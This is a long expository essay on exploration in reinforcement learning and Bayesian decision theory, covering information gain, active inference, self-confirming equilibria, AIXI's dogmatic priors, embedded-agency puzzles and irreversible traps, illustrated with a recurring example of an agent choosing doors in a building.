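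Posterior sampling needs no bonus, and the agent solves only one ordinary MDP at a time, but the method relies heavily on the prior. An agent whose prior rules out a larder behind the door will never sample a building that has one there. Osband and colleagues offer a version for problems too large for a table. Their agent samples a plausible value function instead of an environment, by fitting its estimates to data with random noise added.

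### Choosing the action that teaches most

The methods so far explore in order to find reward. Little and Sommer give their agent no reward at all and have it learn the environment as fast as possible. They measure its ignorance by "missing information". For each row of the table, this is the number of bits lost by using the agent's estimated probabilities P̂ in place of the true ones, P:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

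The total over all rows is zero when the model is perfect. The agent cannot compute this total without knowing the true probabilities, but it can predict how much one more try will reduce it. For each possible next state, it works out what its row would become after seeing that state and measures, in the same way, how many bits separate the new row from the old one. It then averages these values over the next states, using its current probabilities. Little and Sommer prove that this average, the "predicted information gain", equals the expected drop in missing information if the agent's prior is right.

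With one imaginary count per room, the model gives the door in B a 1/5 chance of leading to each room. Trying the door once would change this to 2/6 for the room it led to and 1/6 for each of the others, whichever room that was. The old and new probabilities differ by 0.070 bits, so that is the predicted gain from trying the door. The model also gives the lift a 1/5 chance of reaching each room, but after 1,000 rides, one more has a predicted gain of only about 0.000003 bits.

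An agent that sought unpredictable outcomes rather than information would not distinguish the lift from the door. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, call this a "curiosity trap", in which the agent keeps choosing actions whose results are random and so never become predictable.

Little and Sommer tested the idea in 200 random worlds of each of three kinds. In "dense" worlds of ten states, any action could lead to any state. The mazes had 36 rooms. In "1-2-3" worlds of 20 states, the three actions had one, two and three equally likely results, respectively. Their benchmark was an agent that, unlike an ordinary one, could jump to any state before acting.

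In the dense worlds, random actions were almost as good as the benchmark. In the mazes, an agent that chose the action with the largest immediate gain learned no faster than a random one, again because it was short-sighted. An agent that planned ten steps ahead, treating predicted gains like rewards, did far better. It also beat the short-sighted agent in the 1-2-3 worlds, but by a smaller margin.

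Simple counting rules did worse. Always taking the least-tried action in the current state, as E3 does in unknown states, was no better than chance in any of the worlds. E3 also plans routes between states, and that planning seems to be what matters. Heading for the least-visited states helped in the mazes, though much less than planning for information did, and was worse than chance in the other two worlds.

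The planning agent was scored on the same quantity it was maximizing, which could have favored it. Little and Sommer therefore also stopped the agents at several points and gave them tasks, such as reaching a given state or collecting as much reward as possible over 100 steps with randomly placed rewards. Only the planning agent was always among the best. This is fairly good evidence that its advantage wasn't just a result of the scoring, but the worlds were small and the agents had the correct priors. Little and Sommer report that agents that had to estimate part of the prior soon caught up. They also discarded 1-2-3 worlds in which some states could become unreachable, so the tests provide little evidence about places like the cellar.

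### Novelty in active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, associated mainly with Karl Friston, in which an agent makes all its choices using a single quantity called expected free energy. *Planning and navigation as active inference* splits this quantity into three parts. An action scores well if it is likely to lead to outcomes the agent prefers, if it reveals which hidden state the agent is in ("salience"), or if it teaches the agent about the probabilities in its own model ("novelty"). *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* describes novelty as the question "what would happen if I did this".

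When the agent can see its state, as it can in the rooms, salience drops out of the score, leaving preference plus novelty. For a Dirichlet row, novelty depends on the real and imaginary counts. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* explains that the novelty term uses a weight that shrinks as the agent gains experience, because it is built from the inverses of the counts. If S is the number of possible next states and n is the row's total count, novelty is roughly (S − 1)/(2n) nats, or about 1.44 times that in bits.

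Novelty differs from Little and Sommer's predicted gain. It is the information that the next result carries about the row, which works out to the missing information that the agent expects the row to have now. The predicted gain is the amount by which one more try should reduce this. The two scores and a count bonus with β = 1 therefore shrink at different rates:

| Pair | Times tried | Count bonus | Novelty (bits) | Predicted gain (bits) |
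|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-door | 0 | no limit | 0.47 | 0.070 |
| A-door | 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.039 |
| A-walk | 10 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| Lift | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |

In simulations, a novelty term leads agents to explore what they have not yet learned. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a simulated rat avoids places it has already visited and covers a maze almost as efficiently as possible, but it no longer does so when the novelty term is removed from its score. In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), an agent starts at a junction with a gate that leads to an unknown place. As it probes the gate, its error about where the gate leads falls from 0.83 to 0.18, and it turns to a cue elsewhere. An agent that forgets what it has learned after every trial keeps probing the gate indefinitely.

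### Reward or knowledge?

Little and Sommer argue that exploration has its own motive. They cite the psychologist D. E. Berlyne, who doubted that curiosity could come from hunger, thirst or fear of pain, since it appears so soon after birth. They also criticize Friston's theory, arguing that an agent that minimizes surprise should visit as few states as possible. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, reply that such an agent tries to match the outcomes it expects to the outcomes it desires, so if it desires several outcomes, it has a reason to visit several states.

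Most reinforcement learning researchers take the opposite view, that exploration is valuable only for the reward it adds. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares the two views on equal terms, using active inference and Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm that takes an optimistic value from the upper end of its posterior. In this comparison, agents that always take the highest-scoring action differ only in what they add to the score to encourage exploration.

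When the reward is fixed, novelty shrinks too fast to correct some early mistakes. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.4 and another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. In about 5% of cases, the second action will give a reward of 1 at most twice in its first ten tries, so its average will be 0.2 or less. A count bonus of 0.32 can still raise an average of 0.2 above 0.4, so the agent tries the action again. Novelty at that point is only about 0.04 nats, so an agent that relies on it gives up on the better action and never gathers the data that would correct its mistake. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that giving novelty a larger fixed weight does not solve the problem. In some environments, the agent still abandons the best action with a probability that does not shrink however long it runs, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

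The repair uses the square root of novelty, which shrinks at the same rate as the error, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. The regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. But the guarantee is still worse than Bayes-UCBVI's, by a factor that can be as large as the square root of the number of states. So with one fixed reward, seeking information gives no advantage even after the repair.

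The result reverses if someone chooses a new goal for each episode after looking at the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus covers the likely error for any goal chosen beforehand. But an opponent who has seen the data can pick a goal that depends on the group of states whose probability the agent has most underestimated, and the regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The repaired novelty bonus doesn't depend on the goal, so it covers every group at once, much like the bound on the summed error of a row. With a uniform prior, its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of steps. An agent that sets its own goals from its own experience can cause the same problem without an opponent.

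These findings fit with Little and Sommer's. Their agents learned first and received their tasks afterwards, a setting where broad knowledge should help. A reward-driven rule suits an agent that already knows its goal, since the agent can ignore whatever cannot affect its plans. The agent in the building has one fixed reward, but either rule would send it to the door in C once it knows the larder. At that point, the door has both the highest optimistic value and the highest expected information gain, 0.070 bits.

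## Can an agent stay wrong forever about what it never tries?

Suppose that after its 28 steps, when it has opened only A's door, the agent believes that each untried door has a 98% probability of leading to a cellar and otherwise leads to something with a value of 10. Opening either door then looks worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Walking on is worth 0.346 in B and 0.274 in C, so the agent opens neither door and keeps going round A, B and C. The earlier comparison of two buildings proved that these laps give no evidence about the doors, so the agent's belief will never change. It is right about the door in C but wrong about the door in B, and opening that door would make its laps worth ten times as much.

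The agent has reasoned correctly. The 0.2 already includes the value of anything it could learn by opening the door, because it could not use what it learned in a cellar. If it expected a bad door to lead back to A instead, opening the door in B would look worth 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.274 ≈ 0.47, and the agent would open it. Even a small change in belief could matter. If the agent were 97% sure that a door was bad, opening it would look worth 0.3, which is too little in B but enough in C, where the agent would open the door and find the real cellar.

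### Acting on the best estimate

Control theorists met this problem in the 1970s. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied an agent with a finite list of candidate models, one of them true. Each candidate has its own fixed policy, for example the one that would be best if that candidate were true. At every step the agent finds the candidate that makes its record most probable and follows that candidate's policy. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the agent eventually settles on one candidate P*, with a policy π*, such that

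$$P^{*}(s'\mid s,\pi^{*}(s))=P(s'\mid s,\pi^{*}(s))$$

for all states s and s′, where P is the true environment. The agent's final model is right about the actions it takes. The theorem guarantees nothing about any other action, so π* may be a poor policy.

Each time the agent takes an action, candidate models that are wrong about that action fall in the ranking relative to those that are right. A candidate that is wrong only about other actions is not penalized, so it can remain top-ranked forever if its own policy avoids those actions. A model in which both doors lead to cellars is one example.

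Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) compare this result with an earlier one in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. Mandl showed in 1974 that such an agent finds the true model if any two candidate models disagree about every action in every state, because every action then tests all of them. But this condition fails even for a choice between two slot machines, where two candidates can disagree about one machine and agree about the other.

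The errors that survive all lean the same way. Write J(M, π) for the average reward per step that policy π earns in model M, and J*(M) for the highest average that any policy can earn there. The model and the world agree on everything π* does, so π* earns the same in both. It is the best policy in the model but perhaps not in the world, and therefore

$$J^{*}(P^{*})=J(P^{*},\pi^{*})=J(P,\pi^{*})\le J^{*}(P)$$

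The fearful agent expects a best average reward of about 0.031 per step (0.1 per lap of 3.25 steps), while the true best is about 0.31. An agent that overrates an action finds out by trying it, but it has no reason to try an action it underrates.

Kumar and Becker turned this observation into a remedy in 1982. Before comparing the candidates, the agent multiplies each one's likelihood by its best average reward raised to a power α. If the record fits a cellar and a larder behind B's door equally well, the larder's score is then about 10^α times the cellar's, or 100 times at α = 2, and the agent opens the door. The power has to grow without limit, so that it eventually outweighs any lead that bad luck gave to a candidate whose best average reward is too low. But it has to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that repeated tries can still rule out a candidate whose best average reward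 is too high. The remedy is an early form of the optimism in R-MAX. Mete and colleagues prove that, with a version of it, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. However, they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time under every policy, which excludes cellars.

Many current agents face the same difficulty. DreamerV3, which learns to play video games, fits a neural world model to its record and then trains its policy on trajectories generated by that model. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) point out that this is certainty equivalence again. Following Kumar and Becker, they add a training term that nudges the model's predicted transitions towards high rewards. With this term, DreamerV3's mean score on the Atari100K benchmark rose from 97% to 153% of the human reference score. Some of the large gains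 came on games with rare rewards, such as Private Eye, where exploration should matter most, but others came on games with frequent rewards, so better exploration may not explain all of the improvement.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when an agent that never explores on purpose gets stuck. They begin with bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and there are no states. The agent knows a set of possible reward functions, always takes the best action under the one that fits its data best, and starts with at least one sample. A "decoy" is a false reward function in this set that gives the correct average reward for the action it ranks best, even though that action is not actually the best. If there is no decoy, the agent's regret grows only logarithmically. If there is one,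 and the agent starts with a single sample of each action, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best action forever.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. An agent that knows nothing connecting the two tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the better action gives 0 on its trial and the worse one gives 1. The better action's average then stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the agent never tries the better action again. If the agent knew that the two true averages add up to 1.2, it would not stay wrong, because learning that the worse action's average is 0.5 would reveal that the other's is 0.7.

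The probability of getting stuck can be very small, and Slivkins and colleagues say it looks difficult to work out in general. Their result also covers episodic reinforcement learning. They add that any reasonable algorithm succeeds when there is no decoy, so the greedy agent does well only on problems that are easy anyway.

### Trial by river

When several agents interact, a false belief can last even if everyone is patient and willing to experiment. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a situation in which all players do what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be false, but nobody sees evidence against them. A Nash equilibrium also requires each player to be right about what would happen if they changed their own move. The fearful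 agent in the building is the one-player case of a self-confirming equilibrium.

In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine ask which false beliefs can survive among people who learn rationally. Their example is the second law of the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which required an accused man to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took his house. The law seems to rest on the superstition that the guilty drown more often than the innocent. But if people would believe that, the Babylonians could have taught children that lightning strikes criminals, and done without judges and witnesses.

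Whether a false belief lasts depends on who can test it and how often. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, young people start out believing what they learned as children, but with some doubt, and they are patient enough to experiment. The belief that lightning is more likely to strike criminals cannot last, because young people commit a few crimes, see that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and continue committing crimes.

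If the belief is about the river, young people also commit a few crimes. Their neighbours accuse them, they often drown, and they learn that crime does not pay, which is true. Crime becomes rare. The false part of the belief, that the river spares the innocent, matters only to accusers, who have to choose between naming the culprit and naming someone they would like to be rid of. Suppose the river drowns anyone half the time, punishment costs 10, and a false accusation brings the accuser a benefit of 2:

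| Accusation | Accuser's true average payoff | Payoff the accuser expects |
|---|---|---|
| True | −5 | −5 |
| False | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 10 = −8 |

Lying would raise the accuser's payoff by 2, but the accuser expects it to lower the payoff by 3. Suppose the accuser sees a 5% chance that guilt has no effect on what happens in the river, and that one lie would settle the question. The lie lowers the accuser's expected payoff by 2.75. If the accuser made an accusation every period and had a discount factor of 0.99 per period, the knowledge would be worth about 0.05 × 2 × 99 = 9.9, so the lie would be worthwhile. With one accusation every 500 periods, the knowledge is worth less than 0.001, so the accuser keeps telling the truth and never learns. Greater patience does not necessarily help, because crimes also become rarer in the limit that Fudenberg and Levine study.

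The river is essential because accusers have to guess what will happen there after a false accusation. If their word alone decided the punishment and they ran no risk, they would know that lying was profitable, and honest accusations would stop.

Fudenberg and Levine conclude that false beliefs two or more steps away from what people normally do last longer than false beliefs one step away. They prove this only for a restricted class of games and for some starting beliefs. They also mention a weak point in the example, which is that a criminal who accuses someone else to cover up the crime could have plenty of chances to lie.

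The lightning belief may last longer than they suggest. In their model, a player struck by lightning suffers a penalty and continues to the next round. Someone who took "struck dead" literally would, like the fearful agent in B, see nothing to gain from testing the belief, because the answer would come too late to use.

### When it pays to stop learning

Even a perfectly rational learner can give up on the best option too early. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and chooses from a finite set of prices. The seller optimally weighs the cost of experiments against their future benefit, but may still never learn which price is best. After a run of bad luck with the best price, the seller can think it so unlikely to be the best that another trial isn't worth the cost.

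Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended this to a wide range of problems. The agent's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth. Depending on the problem, it may be optimal for the agent to learn everything or to stop before then.

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with two possible demand curves. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. The curves cross at p = 1, where both give 0.5. The best price is about 0.78 if the steeper curve is true and 1.33 if the flatter one is. A seller who gives the flatter curve a probability of two thirds and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer will charge exactly 1, because averaging the curves with these weights gives a purchase probability of 1 − 0.5p. At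 that price a sale is equally probable under both curves, so Bayes' rule leaves the seller's belief at two thirds whether or not the customer buys. The seller therefore charges 1 forever.

The seller earns 0.50 per customer instead of 0.54 or 0.53, a modest but permanent loss. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with other beliefs can also drift towards this price. A seller who avoids prices at which the two curves nearly agree learns which curve is true exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the simple rule keep the expected total loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive, but this limit depends on the seller knowing that one of exactly two curves is true.

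### When the truth is not on the list

In the cases so far, the agent's list of possibilities included the truth, and the agent lacked only the data to find it. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys learners whose list omits the truth. Such a learner can be wrong even about what it observes repeatedly.

Berk showed in 1966 that when no candidate is correct, beliefs settle on the one closest to the truth. The closest candidate is the one that loses the least log probability on average when used in place of the truth. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a learner sees tosses of a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As the tosses continue, the learner becomes more and more certain of 0.6.

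If the list contains only 0.25 and 0.75, the two are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail triples the odds on 0.25, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses that difference is typically around 100, which leaves the learner almost certain of one value or the other. But the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching between the two values.

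When the learner also chooses actions, its choices determine which data the candidate models have to fit. Suppose the agent in the building is certain that all doors behave alike. It has tried the door in A and come back to A, so it concludes that the door in B leads back to B. It therefore values opening that door at 0.9 × 0.346 ≈ 0.31, less than walking on. As a result, it never opens the door and never finds out that its assumption is false. This happens even though the agent has no aversion to cellars and would open a door if it expected to gain from it. Esponda and Pouzo call this kind of stable combination a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is best given the belief and the belief is the best available fit to the data that the action produces.

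Esponda and Pouzo distinguish this from a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the players may have the right model of the game and be wrong only about moves that nobody makes. One trip through the door in B would correct the fearful agent, because its candidate models include the larder or something like it. The same trip would leave the agent that believes all doors are alike with no candidate that fits its record. Esponda and Pouzo mostly set aside how an agent should replace a model it has come to doubt, which other researchers are now studying.

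### The agent that fears hell

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, addresses the problem of missing candidates by starting with a prior over all computable environments. The prior gives more weight to environments that a shorter computer program can describe. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but theorists have treated it as an ideal of intelligent behaviour.

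The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction. A predictor that uses a prior based on program length makes only a limited number of mistakes on a computable sequence, and changing the language changes that number by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so its observations correct a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a bad prior about the actions it avoids.

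Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. Take any policy π that a computer could carry out, however silly, and let ξ be an ordinary universal prior's mixture of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. They then form a new mixture:

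$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior. They call it the dogmatic prior.

As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can shift the balance between them. The hell environment keeps a share of 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary mixture keeps ε/(1+ε). Leike and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, the hell part contributes nothing and the rest contributes at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever following π has an expected value above ε.

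The fearful agent from the start of this section is a small example. On the same scale, its laps are worth 0.027 to 0.035, depending on the room. With ε = 0.02, hell's share is 1/1.02 ≈ 98% and leaving is worth at most 0.0196, so the agent would leave only if its laps became nearly worthless.

Leike and Hutter's results seriously weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal. One version of that claim was that AIXI achieves the highest possible intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This is true if AIXI and the measure use the same prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on a measure that uses a different prior. Under a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

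Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that departs from it at some point, there is a computable environment that, from that point on, rewards the policy forever and gives the rival nothing, so the rival cannot do at least as well everywhere.

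Despite these results, AIXI's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the truth, much as in Borkar and Varaiya's theorem. Bayesian agents also do well in some smaller classes of environment, including MDPs without traps if the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. With a one-step horizon, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences because expected future punishment doesn't affect its choices. But with a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior could make it predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

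How serious this problem is depends on how odd the dogmatic prior is, and Leike and Hutter themselves consider it unnatural. *Musings on Exploration*, an online essay on decision theory, argues that a world in which one particular action triggers a catastrophe needs an extra law of physics. The law makes the world's description longer, and therefore makes the world improbable under a sensible prior. If the law takes 20 bits to describe, the world becomes about a million times less probable. The essay adds that real dangers usually leave evidence elsewhere. For example, people can learn about the effects of a nuclear arsenal from small tests, without firing all of it.

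This seems a fair reply to the suggestion that AIXI would typically be a coward, but it relies on the word "sensible", which is hard to define. One proposal is to allow only languages that can imitate a standard one with a short translation program. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.02, six bits are enough. Translating in the opposite direction takes a longer program, because it has to describe the policy π, but any limit on its length still depends on which language we choose as the standard. We can therefore infer little about how well an agent will do from a proof that it acts optimally by its own prior.

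### The five-and-ten problem

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent can have beliefs about its own behaviour, and these can distort its beliefs about actions it does not take.

Their example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, for an agent that cares only about money. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the ten, it might calculate the probability of each outcome given that it takes the ten:

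$$P(\text{outcome}\mid \text{ten})=\frac{P(\text{outcome and ten})}{P(\text{ten})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

This looks like the empty row for the door in B, but that row was empty because the agent had never tried the door there. Here the 0/0 comes from the agent's certainty about what it will do this time, even if it has taken a thousand ten-dollar bills before. The counting agent avoids this problem because its table treats the action as an input and doesn't assign probabilities to the agent's own choices.

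Agents that reason by logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and the program of its small universe, which pays out the bill the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

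If there is a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the five. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent's logic can show this. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, it can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the five.

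More thinking does not help this agent, because it finds the spurious proof by searching long enough. An agent that acts on the shortest proof would take the ten in this simple universe, where it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But spurious proofs can also be short, and a more complicated universe makes genuine proofs longer while barely lengthening the spurious ones.

An agent can stay wrong about an action it avoids even if it is never quite certain what it will do, so that the 0/0 does not arise. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and would come to harm in many other ways. The probability of a good outcome given that it goes right is therefore well defined but very low, so the agent goes left, even though the right path may be perfectly good. It has mistaken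 the effects of the damage for the effects of the path.

### Making the agent try things

A natural fix for all these agents is to make them try every action occasionally, whatever they believe, as the ε-greedy rule does. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that faced similar choices many times would sometimes take the ten at random and learn that this gets it ten dollars.

For this to work, the agent must not know when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat taking the ten while exploring as a separate case from taking it normally, and learn nothing about the normal case. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest a rule under which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

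Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. They give the example of a person applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and will not hire the sort of person who steals. A guard who steals at random, on rare occasions, might get away with it, because the interviewer could not have foreseen the theft or might forgive a single lapse. The guard would learn from these episodes that stealing pays. But if the guard adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would foresee it and not hire them.

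*Musings on Exploration* describes the "Troll Bridge" problem, in which an agent can hold a false belief indefinitely. The agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses because of an exploration step. Suppose the agent begins with a low opinion of crossing and explores on 1% of 10,000 occasions. It will cross about 100 times and get 0 every time. It concludes that crossing is worth 0, so it never crosses on purpose, which would have earned it 1. Its estimate of the reward given that it crosses is accurate, since all its crossings are explorations, but the estimate is wrong about what would happen if it chose to cross. Philosophers describe this as the difference between conditionals and counterfactuals.

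According to the essay, this does not count against exploration, because a troll could target almost any method of exploring, including the optimistic ones, by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent's bonus for learning was large. Such a troll interferes with controlled experiments, which anyone needs to find out what causes what, and the essay calls the problem unfair. That is reasonable for trolls, but the security guard's interviewer is a more ordinary case, since people do try to predict each other and respond to what they predict.

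The essay at first treats posterior sampling as an exception. A commenter replies that the agent still chooses at random which environment to assume, and the author concedes that a troll could watch for crossings that did not look best to the agent.

Another essay, *Predictable Exploration*, proposes that the agent explore in a way that others can foresee, so that it learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. The original difficulty returns if the agent can also foresee its exploration, because it is then certain of what it will do. Predictability is also a weakness in games. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, a player who predictably cooperates invites betrayal and so learns to betray.

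The essay suggests exploring whole policies instead, such as "cooperate slightly more often than I expect the other player to". The agent would choose the policy after only a little thought, so that others who think longer can predict the choice but the agent cannot. The essay does not settle how much thought a sensible choice needs, and it notes that a shrewd opponent could refuse to cooperate until the agent offered better terms.

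Rare exploration also gives poor estimates. *Musings on Exploration* notes that errors in conditional probabilities grow as the condition becomes less likely. If an agent takes an action one time in a thousand, an error of 0.0001 in its estimated probability of both taking the action and doing well becomes an error of 0.1 in its estimated probability of doing well given the action.

The essay's main objection is that some actions cannot be undone, so an agent that explores everything will eventually do something disastrous. In the building, nobody predicts the agent's actions, and a door leads to the same place whether the agent opens it on purpose or at random. If the fearful agent chose between its two actions at random on 1% of its steps, it would open the door in B about once in 200 laps, which would correct its false belief about that door. But it would open the door in C just as often,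 so it would have a roughly even chance of ending up in the cellar before it saw the larder.

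## What if exploring is dangerous or impossible?

The R-MAX agent, which assigns the maximum value to every action it has not tried enough, has learned about the larder and walked on to C, where it values the door at 10 and walking at 7.19. It opens the door and lands in the cellar. It also values the cellar's two untried actions at 10 each, so it tries each of them twice before it knows that neither leads out. It has collected 4.1 since it began to explore and will never collect anything again. On the larder loop, it would have kept collecting about 0.31 per step.

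A more careful agent in C would weigh the risk first. Now that it knows the larder, walking on is worth 0.9 × 3.04 ≈ 2.74. Suppose it gives the cellar a probability of p and otherwise expects the best thing conceivable, a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 10. Opening the door then pays only if

$$10\,(1-p)>2.74,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<0.73$$

The limit on p is lower if the alternative to the cellar is anything less than the best possible outcome. If the agent expects either the cellar or a second larder that leads back to A, opening the door is worth 3.46(1 − p), so it should open the door only if p is below 0.21. An agent in B should be more cautious still, because it would have to leave the larder loop to reach the door in C. It should make the trip only if p is below 0.63 when the alternative is the best possible outcome, and not at all when it is a second larder.

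The agent cannot learn p from its record, because everything it has experienced so far is equally probable whether C's door leads to a cellar or a palace. The same was true of the two buildings that differed only in the door in B. So p must come from the prior, and even a plausible prior may mislead. For example, an agent that expects doors to be alike would take the larder as a good sign and be more willing to open the door in C.

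### Assuming that no mistake is permanent

Most guarantees for learning agents assume away the problem of irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some theorems require that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out inescapable states like the cellar. Others assume the agent returns to its starting point after every episode. A less obvious form, as in the count of poor steps, judges the agent only from its current state and so doesn't penalize it for having fallen into the cellar.

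The assumption remains common. In 2026, Kueffner and colleagues still let the learner reset the system to its initial state, and they note that it deliberately explores unsafe states. This is fine in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming every mistake is reversible is worse than most simplifications. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse on real noise. But if an algorithm assumes every mistake is reversible, it has no reason to avoid the irreversible ones and may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

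### Traps defeat every learner

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two environments to show why some assumption is necessary. In the first, action a always gives a reward of 1, while action b leads to a trap, a state where all rewards are 0 forever. In the second, a and b are swapped. Let q be the probability that the agent's first action is a. The agent then falls into the trap on its first action with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so in one of the two environments the agent's expected loss grows in proportion to its lifetime.

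In the same example, an agent whose prior gives each environment a probability of one half still expects to lose at least half of the available reward, whatever it does and however long it lives. Theorists call a prior learnable if some algorithm's expected loss, as a share of the available reward, shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. A prior that includes environments with traps is generally unlearnable. The agent can still take the action with the highest expected value under its prior, as the careful agent in C does, but more experience is not guaranteed to bring it close to the best policy.

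Some algorithms have good guarantees only because past mistakes don't count against them. Kosoy warns that if such a guarantee covers a broad enough class of environments, the algorithm will eventually enter every trap it encounters, because it will try the action that leads there.

### The agent that has to try everything

A weaker goal is for the agent to eventually act well from wherever it is. Lattimore and Hutter made this precise in 2011. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. These environments include some whose rules change from one day to the next.

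Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent can meet the strong version if it does not become ever more farsighted. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to start one when it expects to learn more from it. Because its prior contains finite uncertainty, its exploration gradually dies away, but it never rules out an expedition from which it still expects to learn.

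In the 2020 paper, the same three researchers proved that this kind of success is dangerous. Their theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, as it would if the agent could collect nearly the highest reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated. An agent with no way left to harm itself has usually lost much of its power to do anything else.

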